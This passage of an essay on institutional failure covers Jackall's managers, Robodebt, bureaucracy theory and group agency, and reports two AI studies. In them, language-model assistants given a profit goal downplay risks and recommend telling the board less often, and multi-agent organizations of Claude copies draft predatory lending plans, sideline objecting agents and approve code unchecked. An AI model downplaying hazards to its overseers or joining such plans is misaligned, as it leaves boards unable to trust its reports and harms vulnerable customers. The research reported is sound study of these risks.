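The classic description of this comes from *Moral Mazes* (1988), by the American sociologist Robert Jackall, who interviewed managers at several large companies in the early 1980s. In the companies he studied, credit went to the bosses, who set general goals and left their subordinates to work out how to meet them. This spared the bosses tedious details and knowledge that might make them feel or look guilty. Subordinates learned that their superiors disliked bad news and tended to blame whoever brought it.

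In one of Jackall's cases, a chemical company ran a coking plant that baked coal in a huge battery of ovens. In 1975 the battery was weakening, and a proper repair would have cost $6 million. The chief executive had signaled that he wanted to put off unnecessary spending, so nobody pressed for the repair and managers patched the ovens for four years. Then the battery collapsed. The company broke a contract with a steel producer, violated pollution rules and ended up with a bill of more than $100 million. No one had decided to let the ovens fail, but each year it was safer for a manager to find a little money for patches than to ask superiors for $6 million.

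Jackall also noticed that ambitious managers moved on quickly, so their mistakes often came to light after someone else had taken over. That gives a manager a reason to hide a problem even if he expects it to get worse. Jackall's evidence comes from interviews and observation at a handful of firms, so it can show how the filter works but not how many companies have one.

#### A sentence about profit

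In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) tested one link in such a chain with large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. He had eight models, each from a different company, act as an assistant at a fictional maker of cleaning products. The assistant read a single report and told the finance chief and the board what it had found.

All three reports in the experiment contained a worrying sign and a reassuring comment from an expert. In one, accidents had risen from one to two to four in successive quarters, and the safety coordinator pointed out that the total was still below a threshold. In another, the night shift had far more near-misses than the other shifts, which a manager attributed to its good reporting habits. In the third, an eye irritation test of a bathroom cleaner gave a result right on the border of a stricter warning label.

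Some assistants received no business goal. Others received a short passage that made maximizing the company's profitability their main objective and reminded them neither to escalate routine matters nor to miss serious risks. This passage was the only difference. Over 3,600 trials, it raised the share of responses that dismissed the risk by 6.8 percentage points and lowered the share that recommended telling the board from 74.4% to 60.5%. When a third version also said that missed hazards can be costly, 66.0% recommended telling the board, still fewer than with no business goal.

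The models hadn't overlooked the danger. Their written reasoning acknowledged it in more than 99% of trials, with or without the profit goal. What changed was the use they made of money. Without the goal, 56% of the reasoning texts argued that escalating would save the company money in the long run, and 24% used financial arguments to dismiss the risk. With it, the figures were 46% and 36%. The models also rated the same facts as less severe, so a board member who read only the ratings would have had no way to tell that anything was missing. (A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, but the board recommendations don't depend on it.)

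A follow-up with four of the models suggests that greed explains little of this behavior. Telling the models to maximize efficiency and telling them to maximize growth each increased dismissals by 9.7 points, slightly more than a bare profit goal did (8.3 points). Even an instruction to use sound business judgment increased them by 7.2 points, while an instruction to pursue safety had almost no effect.

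The effect varied widely between models. Three models, from Google, Anthropic and Alibaba, showed almost no effect, while OpenAI's o4-mini dismissed risks about 21 points more often with the profit goal. In a small extra test, that gap shrank to about 3 points when o4-mini had to reason for longer. With only eight models, the average effect also depends on the statistical method used to handle the differences between them, and under one of So's five methods it falls just short of the usual standard of significance.

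A sceptic can say that the models were only following instructions, since a company that puts profit first has asked for some change in what its staff report. One reply is that if the models were merely obeying, an instruction to put safety first should have changed their reports too. That isn't decisive, because a model that already gives safety a lot of weight has little to change. But the sceptic's reading is hardly more reassuring, because the owners of a real company would still want to know that its accidents had doubled twice, and an instruction most of them would consider harmless would make them less likely to find out.

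The damage would also build up over several layers. If three such assistants in a row each had to recommend a warning for it to reach the board, and each decided independently at So's average rates, the share of warnings getting through would be 41% without the profit goal and 22% with it.

### The same model, alone and in a company

So's experiment changes what one assistant is told and leaves open whether well-behaved agents can go wrong merely because they work as a group. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the test at the start of this section. The researchers gave the same task to one AI model working alone and to an **AI organization**, several agents with different roles that communicate and work toward a common goal. In the main experiment, every agent was a copy of Claude Opus 4.1, a model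 made by Anthropic, where most of the researchers work.

Ten of the 12 tasks were for a consultancy. In each, a client asks for a plan to do something such as increase profits from loans, sell more painkillers or shrink a workforce, and the case resembles conduct for which an American federal agency has penalized real companies. In the organization, managers, specialists and interns e-mailed one another, and a communications director wrote the final proposal. The single agent was given a list of the same roles and told to simulate their discussion before writing. Several AI models then graded the proposals from 1 to 7, once for business value and once for ethics, using criteria adapted from the principles on which Anthropic trains Claude.

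The organizations wrote more effective proposals than the single agent but scored much lower on ethics, by 2.92 points on average. Part of that gap came from the single agent refusing some requests altogether, which earned a perfect ethics score and a poor business score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points.

Automatic graders might reward cautious wording, so Shen and colleagues also paid ordinary people to read 74 of the proposals. They asked the readers to judge what would happen if a company carried out each plan, without telling them which system had written it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the readers gave the single agent's proposals an average of 0.72 and the organizations' proposals 0.38. Only one person rated each proposal, and the human and automatic scores correlated only moderately (0.57), so the size of the gap is less certain than its direction.

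#### What happened inside

The loan task illustrates the difference. A bank wants to find more borrowers like its most profitable ones. It reports that these are often poor or belong to minorities, and that they are profitable because they extend their loans and pay late fees. In one run, the single agent refused to help target vulnerable people and proposed fairer loans with clear terms. Its response scored 7 for ethics and 2 for business value. An organization of agents running the same model proposed looking for customers in postal districts with household incomes below $45,000 and offering them refinancing that would keep them in debt for longer. That response scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business value.

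Some agents in that organization had raised ethical concerns as a reason to stop. The final plan was to carry on, with an added section on documenting business reasons for each decision as legal protection in case a regulator asked.

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages and found two main causes. The first, the toy-train problem, was that agents with narrow roles, such as financial projections or web searches, did their part without considering ethics, while agents with broad roles raised concerns. An agent working alone saw the whole request and always discussed the ethics explicitly.

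The other cause was that agents who noticed a problem failed to correct the rest. In the consultancy, colleagues ignored the objectors' e-mails and then stopped writing to them, so the agent that put the proposal together heard mostly from those who had cooperated. In the software tasks, agents had to approve each other's code, and they often approved it after running the existing tests, without checking whether it conflicted with their own work. Shen and colleagues think having a reviewer may make the other agents less careful, since each can assume somebody else is looking after ethics.

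One of the two software tasks was to recommend news articles that would get many views while keeping misinformation low. False stories were more popular in the data, so the two aims conflicted. In one run, the organization's documentation described a system that would limit misinformation, but another agent had written code that ranked articles higher the more likely they were to be false. Misinformation made up 88% of the system's top 50 recommendations, compared with 20% for a single agent. This looks more like a mistake than greed, and the coder may have just sorted the list the wrong way round. But dividing the work makes such mistakes more likely, because the agent who wrote down the aim never had to make the code fit it.

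Changing the consultancy's structure had only small effects across 90 versions, which had between 3 and 16 agents and various patterns of hierarchy and contact. The instructions to individual agents mattered more. When the researchers told a few agents to ignore ethics, the proposals became less ethical without a matching gain in business value.

#### Where the gap disappears

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Opus 4.5, a later model that Anthropic had tested more specifically for safety as an agent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ethics gap fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy tasks. In the other software task, deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget, it fell from 0.15 to less than 0.01. The organizations also lost most of their advantage in business value. Only the news task kept its full gap of 0.14, because there Opus 4.5 became more careful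 by about the same amount alone and in a group.

Two models from OpenAI showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when it worked alone, so the organization had little room to do worse. GPT-5-mini worked poorly in an organization and often failed to send its e-mails in the right format. When the researchers graded OpenAI's models by OpenAI's own published principles, a gap appeared in only some cases, including the loan task. They report a large gap for another Claude model, Sonnet 4, but in their more detailed results it appears mainly in runs where the agents had instructions to ignore ethics.

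These results show that groups don't always behave worse than their members. The researchers chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, so the size of the gap in Opus 4.1 is weak evidence of how AI organizations behave in ordinary work. The evidence does support their more modest claim that good behaviour by a model on its own doesn't guarantee good behaviour by a team of copies. The Opus 4.5 results suggest that better members can largely close the gap in some kinds of work but leave it unchanged in others.

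#### From copies back to colleagues

When a company behaves badly, it is hard to tell whether its structure is at fault or it has promoted ruthless people. Copies of one model start out the same, so promotion can't explain the gap in Opus 4.1. How the researchers organized the work was enough to produce the gap. A small doubt remains about the job titles, because a model whose instructions include the words "cost analysis specialist" may write the way it has learned such people write.

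This makes one explanation more plausible for human organizations, but it doesn't measure the effect there. The gap could be larger among people, because they have reasons to stay quiet that the agents lacked, such as a mortgage and a boss who decides on their promotion. But an engineer whose emails go unanswered also has options the agents didn't have. She can talk to the recipient in person, and if that fails, she can resign or call a regulator.

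The likeness between the agents and office workers is also weaker evidence than it seems. Language models learn from human writing, including a great deal about how people behave at work, so an agent that defers to a colleague or leaves an awkward one off its e-mails may be imitating people. Companies also train these models to be helpful, and Shen and colleagues think this made the agents too ready to accommodate each other. A tired employee who approves a colleague's work without reading it may do so for different reasons.

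The volunteers in the mouse experiments were real people with real money at stake, but they were strangers in a laboratory with no boss or career to protect. Researchers could combine the strengths of both approaches by giving some volunteers the bank's entire request, dividing it among others in teams, and comparing the plans. If the teams' plans were worse, researchers could then vary the pay and the risk of losing the job.

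## How do government agencies go wrong without a profit motive?

A government agency has no shareholders, and its managers can't pocket what it doesn't spend. A benefits office has no direct equivalent of the financial incentive that can lead a chemical company to pollute. Agencies still do serious harm, which researchers have variously blamed on rigid rules, ambitious officials and badly chosen targets.

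### When the rules become the point

The German sociologist Max Weber, whose account of bureaucracy is the starting point for most later writers, thought bureaucracy had spread because it worked better than the alternatives. Rulers had often given offices to relatives and favourites, who ran them for their own benefit. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) summarizes Weber's ideal type, or deliberately simplified model, as a disciplined hierarchy of professionals who win their posts on merit and apply rules impersonally. A widow who asks such an office for her pension can predict the answer, because the clerk knows the regulations and is supposed to apply them regardless of her family connections.

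These officials also have secure careers. Weber (1922) observes in *Economy and Society* that regular disciplinary procedures stop a superior from treating subordinates as he pleases. Ideally, an official who doesn't fear for his job can refuse an improper order.

The American sociologist Robert Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, accepted that bureaucracy is efficient and asked what problems the same arrangements cause. An office that must treat thousands of cases alike needs staff who reliably follow rules, so it trains them to feel strongly about doing so. To be safe, it instils more devotion to the rules than the work requires, much as an engineer designs a bridge to carry more than its expected load. The staff then come to value the rules for their own sake rather than as a means to an end, which Merton calls the displacement of goals. The habits that make the office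 efficient in general then make it fail in cases that nobody foresaw when drafting the rules.

His example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalization bureau ruled that his trip to Antarctica had interrupted his residence, although he had gone on a ship flying the American flag, as a member of an American expedition, to a base on land that Americans claimed.

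Merton thinks officials' careers reinforce the habit of sticking to rules, because promotion by seniority and a pension reward people who never break one. An unhappy client also can't go elsewhere, as she could with a shop. He thinks self-interest is only part of the explanation, because officials also take pride in their routines and resent outsiders who try to change them.

The essay relies on examples, so it doesn't show how often rules defeat their own purpose. Even the Balchen case is less absurd than it looks. The bureau explained that treating the base as American soil would mean ruling on an international question outside its powers. A clerk who bent the rule for a famous pilot would also have to decide which less famous applicants deserved the same favour, and the impersonal rules Weber described exist partly to keep clerks from making such choices.

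### The bureau that wants a bigger budget

Economists have tended to be less charitable about officials' motives. William Niskanen, a former analyst in the American defence department, argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that most things an official might want, such as salary, reputation, power and patronage, grow with the agency's budget. He therefore modelled a bureau as seeking the largest budget it can get.

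In his model, the bureau is the legislature's only supplier. It knows what the legislature would pay for its work and what the work costs, but the legislature doesn't know the cost. The bureau can therefore make a single offer of a set amount of work for a set price, and the legislature accepts if the work is worth at least that price.

Suppose an agency carries out Q thousand safety inspections, which are worth 10Q − Q² million dollars to the legislature and cost 6Q million dollars. Each extra thousand inspections is worth less than the thousand before, because the inspectors visit the most dangerous factories first.

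| Output (Q) | Value | Cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| 3 | 21 | 18 | 3 |
| 4 | 24 | 24 | 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 30 | −5 |

The best output is 2 units, where value exceeds cost by $4 million. But the bureau can offer 4 units for $24 million, and a legislature that must accept the offer or get nothing has no reason to refuse. The third and fourth units cost $6 million each but are worth only $5 million and $3 million, so producing them eliminates the surplus. An auditor would find no idle staff because the inspectors are all busy, though many of them are at factories that hardly need inspecting.

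The model depends on an oddly passive legislature. Miller and Moe objected in *Bureaucrats, Legislators, and the Size of Government* (1983) that legislators can hide how much they value a service, ask for a price per unit and hold hearings on costs. If the legislature in the example learns that each unit costs 6, it can order 2 units and keep the surplus.

There is also evidence against the assumption about motives. Johnson and Libecap (1989), in *Agency Growth, Salaries and the Protected Bureaucrat*, found that working for a growing agency did little to raise American federal employees' pay. Civil service pay scales leave an agency's head little room to raise salaries when the agency grows. Officials might still enjoy the prestige of a large budget, which is harder to measure, but a theory based on self-interest is much weaker if growth barely affects salaries.

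Niskanen later accepted that officials care more about the discretionary part of the budget, which is what is left after the agency has paid the minimum cost of its work. In the example, a bureau run by such officials would produce 2 units, charge 16 for them and spend the spare 4 on pleasant offices and light workloads. The public loses as much as before, but the remedy is different. Fewer inspections would help with the first bureau but do harm with this one, which does the right amount of work and charges too much for it.

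#### Interesting work and independence

Patrick Dunleavy, a British political scientist, doubted that senior officials want large budgets. In *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991), he separated the money an agency spends on its own staff and premises from the money it passes on. If pensions double, a pensions ministry's budget doubles too, but its officials gain nothing from the increase. He thought senior officials would rather do interesting policy work in a small, high-status unit close to ministers. They therefore hand routine work to contractors or other agencies, even if their own organization shrinks, a practice he called **bureau-shaping**.

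Dunleavy's account fits the British reforms that began in 1988, which moved much of the civil service's routine work into separate executive agencies. This doesn't show that officials wanted the reforms for the reasons he gives, because a civil servant who wanted to keep the work might have ended up with the same smaller department. Marsh, Smith and Richards (2000), in *Bureaucrats, Politicians and Reform in Whitehall*, gave politicians more of the credit for the reforms.

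The American political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *Bureaucracy* (1989), found that agencies often prefer autonomy to growth. They want a task that is clearly theirs, with few rivals and few outsiders entitled to interfere. J. Edgar Hoover, for example, long kept the FBI out of narcotics work because he feared that drug dealers would corrupt his agents, even though the work would have brought him more agents and money. Wilson relied on cases, which can't establish how many agencies would turn down a larger budget but are enough to refute the claim that they all want one. An agency that guards its territory may do a different sort of harm by refusing to share information with another agency or to let that agency check its work.

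### When a measure becomes a target

Legislators and ministers can seldom observe the value of an agency's work, so they count something they can observe. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, shows how rewarding the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. For example, a benefits officer must decide claims both quickly and correctly. Her manager can count her decisions each week, but an error comes to light only if somebody appeals, perhaps a year later. If the manager pays a bonus for each decision, she'll decide more claims, partly by spending less time checking them, and a bigger bonus will make the problem worse. This can happen even if she is hardworking and honest.

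Holmström and Milgrom concluded that it may be best to pay no bonus, even for the part of a job that is easy to measure. This depends on the tasks competing for the worker's time or attention, and on her being willing to do some of each without a reward. Someone who works only for bonuses will do little on a flat salary. Where both conditions hold, weak incentives in public offices can be a sensible design rather than a sign of laziness. An employer can also split the job, so that one person does the work that can be counted for a bonus and another does the checking on a salary.

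In 2001, the government began publicly rating English hospitals and ambulance services from zero to three stars, based heavily on waiting times. Managers could lose their jobs over poor ratings. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood studied the results in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006).

The reported share of patients who spent more than four hours in hospital emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to about 5% by 2004. But when independent surveyors asked patients about their visits in 2004–05, only 77% said they had left within four hours, compared with 96% in the official figures. Some patients may have misremembered how long they waited, but many would have to be wrong to explain a gap that large. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the clock started only when they came through the door.

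Ambulance services had to reach 75% of calls about immediately life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Inspectors found that a third of the services had "corrected" some longer response times to less than eight minutes. The services also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening. They applied the label to fewer than 10% of emergency calls in some areas and more than 50% in others.

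An eye hospital provided a clear example of the problem that Holmström and Milgrom described. It met a target for first-appointment waiting times by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which nobody was counting. This took doctors' time away from people with conditions such as glaucoma, who need repeated checks, and at least 25 patients lost some or all of their sight over two years as a result. The wait for a first appointment is still a reasonable thing to measure, and most patients probably do want to be seen soon.

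Bevan and Hood could not tell how much of the improvement was genuine. In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2010) later compared England with Scotland, which had no comparable regime of targets and penalties. They found that the targets shortened waits for planned treatment, with no apparent damage to less closely monitored care or to patients' health when they left hospital. Although the gaming was real, targets do not always do more harm than good. When patients have been waiting more than a year for an operation, even a crude measure may direct effort to where it's needed.

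### Robodebt

Under a scheme the public called Robodebt, an Australian agency seeking savings demanded money from people for more than four years, using a calculation that couldn't establish whether they owed it. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview by Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led a Royal Commission into the scheme.

The Department of Human Services paid social security benefits and recovered overpayments, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for policy and legislation. The law based most benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight, so that people got help when they needed it. The tax office usually had only each employer's total for the year or some other long period. Robodebt divided that total evenly among the fortnights and treated the result as the person's income for each one.

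Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight from July to December, loses her job, and then claims benefit for the 13 fortnights to the end of June. Her employer reports $13,000 for the year, which averages $500 a fortnight. Suppose also that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 in a fortnight. The computer applies the $500 average to each fortnight on benefit and calculates that she was overpaid $200 each time. She receives a bill for $2,600, plus a 10% penalty, although she reported her income truthfully throughout.

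Cases like hers were common. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy who analysed the data for the Royal Commission, found that almost no recipients who had earnings earned a completely stable amount, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. Human Services had sometimes used averages before, but usually with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that their income was steady. Its officers had also investigated discrepancies themselves, in about 20,000 files a year, and asked employers for details where necessary. Robodebt covered 866,857 discrepancies from three past years and left recipients to disprove them, sometimes with payslips five years old, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

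#### How the method got through

The idea came from the Human Services branch that looked for overpayments, where staff were under pressure to review more cases and produce savings. In a June 2014 memo, they wrote that the law was no barrier, citing a section that allowed averaging only in particular circumstances. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) calls this a complete misunderstanding. Human Services' own analysis in 2014 found that more than 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the manual result. This figure doesn't show the size of the differences, but it should have worried anyone planning to bill people using averaging.

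In November 2014, lawyers at Social Services advised that such debts might not be consistent with the legislation, and David Mason, a policy director there, wrote that the method "does not accord with legislation", according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Human Services knew of these objections by January 2015 at the latest. Its officials responded by removing the words "averaging", "smoothing" and "apportioning" from a draft briefing for the ministers.

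The final briefing still warned that the scheme would need a change in the law. On 20 February, Scott Morrison, then minister for social services, approved further work on it. Eleven days later, the draft proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. The version that went to ministers in March didn't mention averaging and said there would be no change in how officials assessed income. Holmes called this false. A lawful version would have needed Parliament to change people's entitlements retrospectively, which would have met strong opposition, and the government couldn't have made the savings without averaging.

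#### Who was warned

The full online scheme began in September 2016 and was soon sending 20,000 notices a week, which matched the number of cases officers had previously reviewed in a year. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those it had dealt with, had debts based on averages. The table lists some of the warnings the departments received before and after then, as the Attorney-General's Department summarizes them.

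| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | About 60% of people in the pilots did not reply, so averaging would apply to many of them | A written briefing for the head of Human Services never went to her |
| Early 2016 | Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, told her superiors that the process missed information needed to calculate debts | The scheme went ahead |
| January 2017 | The acting head of Human Services asked for legal advice | The permanent head had staff stop work on the request |
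| March 2017 | A tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt | Human Services did not appeal, and carried on |
| Mid-2017 | Consultants from PwC had almost finished a critical report | The head of Human Services decided not to take delivery |
| August 2018 | An outside law firm advised in draft that the method was not permissible | Social Services paid the firm but never had the advice finalized |

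Welfare groups and newspapers publicly gave the same warning from December 2016. Human Services replied that about 80% of its first letters had led to a debt, and critics called the remaining 20% an error rate. The main problem, which neither figure showed, was that the department had calculated many of the debts in the 80% by averaging.

#### Why the warnings failed

As in many companies, bad news failed to reach the top, but here senior people also avoided asking for it. Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had received advice against the scheme that she agreed was unequivocal. The Royal Commission accepted that she didn't know in 2015 that Human Services would go ahead with averaging, but concluded that she had refrained from enquiring too closely because Human Services resisted the advice and the minister wanted the scheme. Her colleagues also habitually kept legal advice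 within the department, so no one outside had to confront it. This resembles the territorial behaviour that James Q. Wilson described.

The outside checks ended up relying on the departments they were checking. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government, asked whether the scheme was lawful. Social Services first sent him new advice in favour of averaging and withheld the advice from 2014. When he pressed for earlier advice, its officials supplied both pieces of advice but falsely told him that Human Services had since changed the scheme. The Ombudsman gave great weight to a letter in which the head of Social Services assured him, without having checked, that the scheme was lawful. For the next two years ministers and officials cited the Ombudsman's report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

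The tribunal had no such dependence, but its rulings at that level were unpublished and settled only the case before it. So Human Services could recalculate one person's debt and keep using the same method for everyone else, much as a shop can refund one customer and keep overcharging the rest.

Admitting the mistake also became riskier over time. The Royal Commission noted that if the chief lawyer at Human Services had told a new head of department in 2018 that the legal position was weak, she would have had to explain why she hadn't said so in 2017. These officials had more job security than most employees, which in Weber's account should have let them speak up, but it didn't protect them from embarrassment or from disappointing a minister.

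Niskanen's model explains little of this, since the officials won favour by promising to save public money. The multitask model explains more, because the national budget included a figure for the expected savings, but there was no comparable figure for how many of the debts were real or how the letters affected the people who received them. The failure was nearly the opposite of the one Merton described, since a clerk who clung to the rule about fortnightly income would have stopped the scheme.

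#### What it cost

Two women challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019, and the government took steps to avoid a contested ruling in both cases. In September of that year its most senior legal adviser, the Solicitor-General, confirmed that income averages alone couldn't prove a debt, and in November the government stopped relying on them. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people, nearly $2,000 each on average, and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* gives a wider count of more than 500,000 victims. The Royal Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide after the scheme pursued them, and Commissioner Holmes was confident there had been other such deaths.

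The scheme failed even to save money, which was what its supporters cared about. The government had budgeted for savings of $4.772 billion, but the scheme saved an estimated $406 million and cost $971 million to run and wind up. It lost about $565 million, whereas DuPont made money from PFOA.

Holmes referred six people to Australia's anti-corruption agency. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found serious corrupt conduct by two of them. Mark Withnell, a manager at Human Services, intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal in 2015, and Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The other four, including Morrison and Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services until September 2017, were found not to have engaged in corrupt conduct as the law defines it. The commission did not refer anyone to prosecutors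 because it lacked enough admissible evidence for a criminal case. Deception by two officials helps explain how the scheme began and survived 2017, but many other people also failed to stop it when they had the chance.

Two of the 57 recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) require officials who send a new proposal to Cabinet to state whether it needs a change in the law and to attach any legal advice on the question. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since made these changes to the budget process. They would have made it much harder to leave the 2014 legal advice out of the Cabinet papers, but they do less about officials who don't ask for advice because they would rather not have it. Holmes, the commissioner, also thought that any reform would depend on the government of the day, "because culture is set from the top down".

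## Does an institution have preferences of its own?

People say that DuPont wanted to keep making Teflon, or that an Australian department wanted its savings. Philosophers disagree about whether such sentences can be literally true. Some think that only the people in an institution want anything, and that its name is a convenient label for them. Others think that some institutions want things that can't be traced to any particular member. The answer affects how to reform a harmful institution. If it only pursues its members' goals, then replacing or persuading the right people should reform it. If it has goals of its own, the new people may end up pursuing them too.

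The claim that an institution has no value of its own could mean that it has no final goals beyond those of its members. It could also mean that the institution has no interests that matter for their own sake, so closing it wrongs only the people who relied on it. Either can be true without the other. A chess program pursues checkmate, but switching it off doesn't wrong it. A newborn baby's interests matter a great deal, even though she has hardly any goals.

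### Three directors and a heater

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave the best-known argument that institutions have goals and beliefs. They rely on a modest definition of an agent, which List also uses in *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2015), and don't suppose that a company has a mind separate from its staff. An agent has states that represent how the world is ("beliefs"), states that represent how it would like the world to be ("desires"), and the capacity to act on them. A thermostat barely qualifies, though List sees little point in calling it an agent when its mechanism explains what it does. Shoppers who happen to be in the same supermarket don't qualify as a group agent, because nothing organizes them.

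A **group agent** is an organized collective that forms beliefs and goals, and acts on them, in a way that nobody could work out by looking at each member separately. A board's opinions have to come from its directors, so it is not obvious how this could happen. List and Pettit begin their explanation with a puzzle about voting.

Suppose a company has three directors who agree to release a new heater only if it is both legal and safe.

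| | Legal? | Safe? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's positions are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. If the board votes directly on release, it doesn't release the heater. If it votes on legality and safety and then applies the agreed rule, it releases the heater even though two of the three directors oppose releasing it.

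The **discursive dilemma** generalizes an older puzzle about courts. Pettit's essay *Groups with Minds of Their Own* takes an example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must order a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the defendant to confess. One judge finds only inadmissible evidence, another finds only a forced confession, and the third finds neither. Two judges therefore favour a retrial, but a majority rejects each of the grounds for it. The defendant gets a retrial if the court votes on the retrial itself, but not if it votes on each ground separately.

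The gap can widen with more conditions. Suppose the directors also require that the company could afford a recall, and each director thinks a different one of the three conditions fails. Every condition then passes by two votes to one, so the heater goes on sale even though all three directors think it shouldn't.

A better voting rule won't remove the problem. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that, for questions linked in this way, no rule can meet four conditions at once: work for any consistent opinions the members might hold, always produce complete and consistent answers, give every member equal weight, and settle each question in the same way, using only the members' opinions on that question.

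One way to prevent contradictions is to require a majority of more than two-thirds for every finding. If the board adopted "legal", "safe" and "don't release" together, fewer than a third of the directors would disagree with each, so at least one director would have to accept all three, which the agreed rule forbids. But a board of three would need unanimity for every finding, and Ana, Ben and Carla don't all agree on any of them.

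List and Pettit prefer to give up the last condition and let a board infer its answers to some questions from its answers to others. The board then decides to release the heater because its other findings require it to, much as a person accepts an unwelcome conclusion that follows from what she already believes. Someone who knew only what each director thought could not predict this decision, since the same three people would keep the heater in the warehouse under a different procedure. For List and Pettit, this makes the board an agent in its own right.

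Boards also have to be consistent over time. Suppose that in January Ana and Ben outvote Carla and decide against borrowing, and in March Ana and Carla outvote Ben and decide to build a factory. In June, Ben and Carla want to keep paying the dividend, but the company can't afford both the dividend and the factory unless it borrows. Each director's own plan is workable, but the company can't carry out all three majority decisions. If the board wants banks and builders to trust its word, it has to overrule the majority in June.

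List also has a simpler argument. Economists predict how firms behave in markets by modelling each firm as a single decision maker, and he thinks we should provisionally believe in the things our best theories refer to. This argument is weaker, because scientists also get good predictions from descriptions they know to be false. For example, an astronomer can calculate a planet's orbit by treating the planet as a single point.

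Even if the voting argument succeeds, it doesn't show that the board has a final goal of its own. Ana, Ben and Carla disagree about the facts, but they all want to sell the heater only if it is legal and safe. The board shares that goal, even though it has reached a conclusion that most of them reject. The dilemma also does little to explain how DuPont came to keep using PFOA, since the memo from its 1984 meeting recorded a consensus.

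### People acting in roles

Individualists think that talk of what a company intends is shorthand for what people do, just as "the jury went to lunch" means that the jurors did. Kirk Ludwig develops this view in *From Plural to Institutional Agency* (2017). When a company signs a lease, a manager signs it, and her signature binds the company because other people accept that someone in her position may sign for them. Similarly, "the company intends to open a shop in Leeds" means roughly that people with the authority to make such plans have made one, and that others now have a duty to help.

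On this view, the heater goes on sale because three people agreed on a rule, voted and then honoured the result. Ben and Carla could call another vote that afternoon and stop the release. If they don't, they must have reasons of their own, such as respect for the procedure or a fear of looking inconsistent in court. An observer who knows the rule, the directors' opinions and their reasons can explain the release without supposing that the board has a mind.

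The directors may also anticipate the result and vote tactically. Ben thinks the heater is legal but unsafe. If he mainly wants to keep it off the market, he can vote that it is illegal too. The board then finds it illegal by two votes to one and rejects it, even though it voted on the premises. Franz Dietrich and List studied such tactics in *Strategy-Proof Judgment Aggregation* (2007) and found that if members care only about the final decision, voting on the premises leads to the same decision as voting on the conclusion.

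Tactical voting also makes a board's official findings a poor guide to what anyone thinks. If Carla uses the same trick as Ben, the minutes will record that the heater is both illegal and unsafe, although most of the board believes it is legal and most believes it is safe. An outsider who read the minutes as the beliefs of a group agent would be badly misled, but could understand them by knowing what Ben and Carla wanted.

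Not everyone votes this way. A director who may have to defend her vote in court has a reason to vote honestly, and one who can't guess how the others will vote may not know which dishonest vote would help her. *Accounting for groups* compares the theory with data on how a powerful international regulatory board reached its judgments. The board departed from each of List and Pettit's conditions, in ways easily explained by looking at individual members. One board can't settle the matter for all institutions, but the study suggests that anyone who could watch some apparent group agents deliberate would see only individuals arguing.

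Individualists often add that the members could change the rules. Three directors could do this in one meeting, but a clerk in a department of thousands can't, and even a minister may need Parliament to pass a law. The members of such a department could change its rules together only in the sense that all English speakers could together change the word for bread. A rule can therefore constrain everyone in an institution even if none of them currently wants it.

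An individualist can accept this, because a rule that is hard to change is still not a desire. Both sides expect the same people to act differently under different rules, much as the copies of one AI model in the experiment by Shen and colleagues acted differently alone and in an organization. They disagree about whether to call the arrangement of people and rules an agent. Someone redesigning a benefits office can probably do it well without settling that question.

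### Who deserves the blame

The question is harder to avoid when something terrible has happened. Britain's National Health Service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood products despite a known and significant risk of infection. In *How to Hold Mixed Human-AI Groups Responsible*, the philosopher David Storrs-Fox writes that many doctors, managers and politicians deserve blame, but that each person's share may be small because some contributed little and others were under pressure or understood only part of the situation. He thinks the British state, as a group, may be the only party that is fully culpable.

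That conclusion doesn't follow from the size of the harm alone. An avalanche can kill as many people as a crime even though no one is to blame for it, so a shortfall in individual blame doesn't prove that there is another culprit. Storrs-Fox also needs the claim that the state can understand moral considerations and act on them. He thinks a group of people can do this through its members, just as Boeing builds planes through its members.

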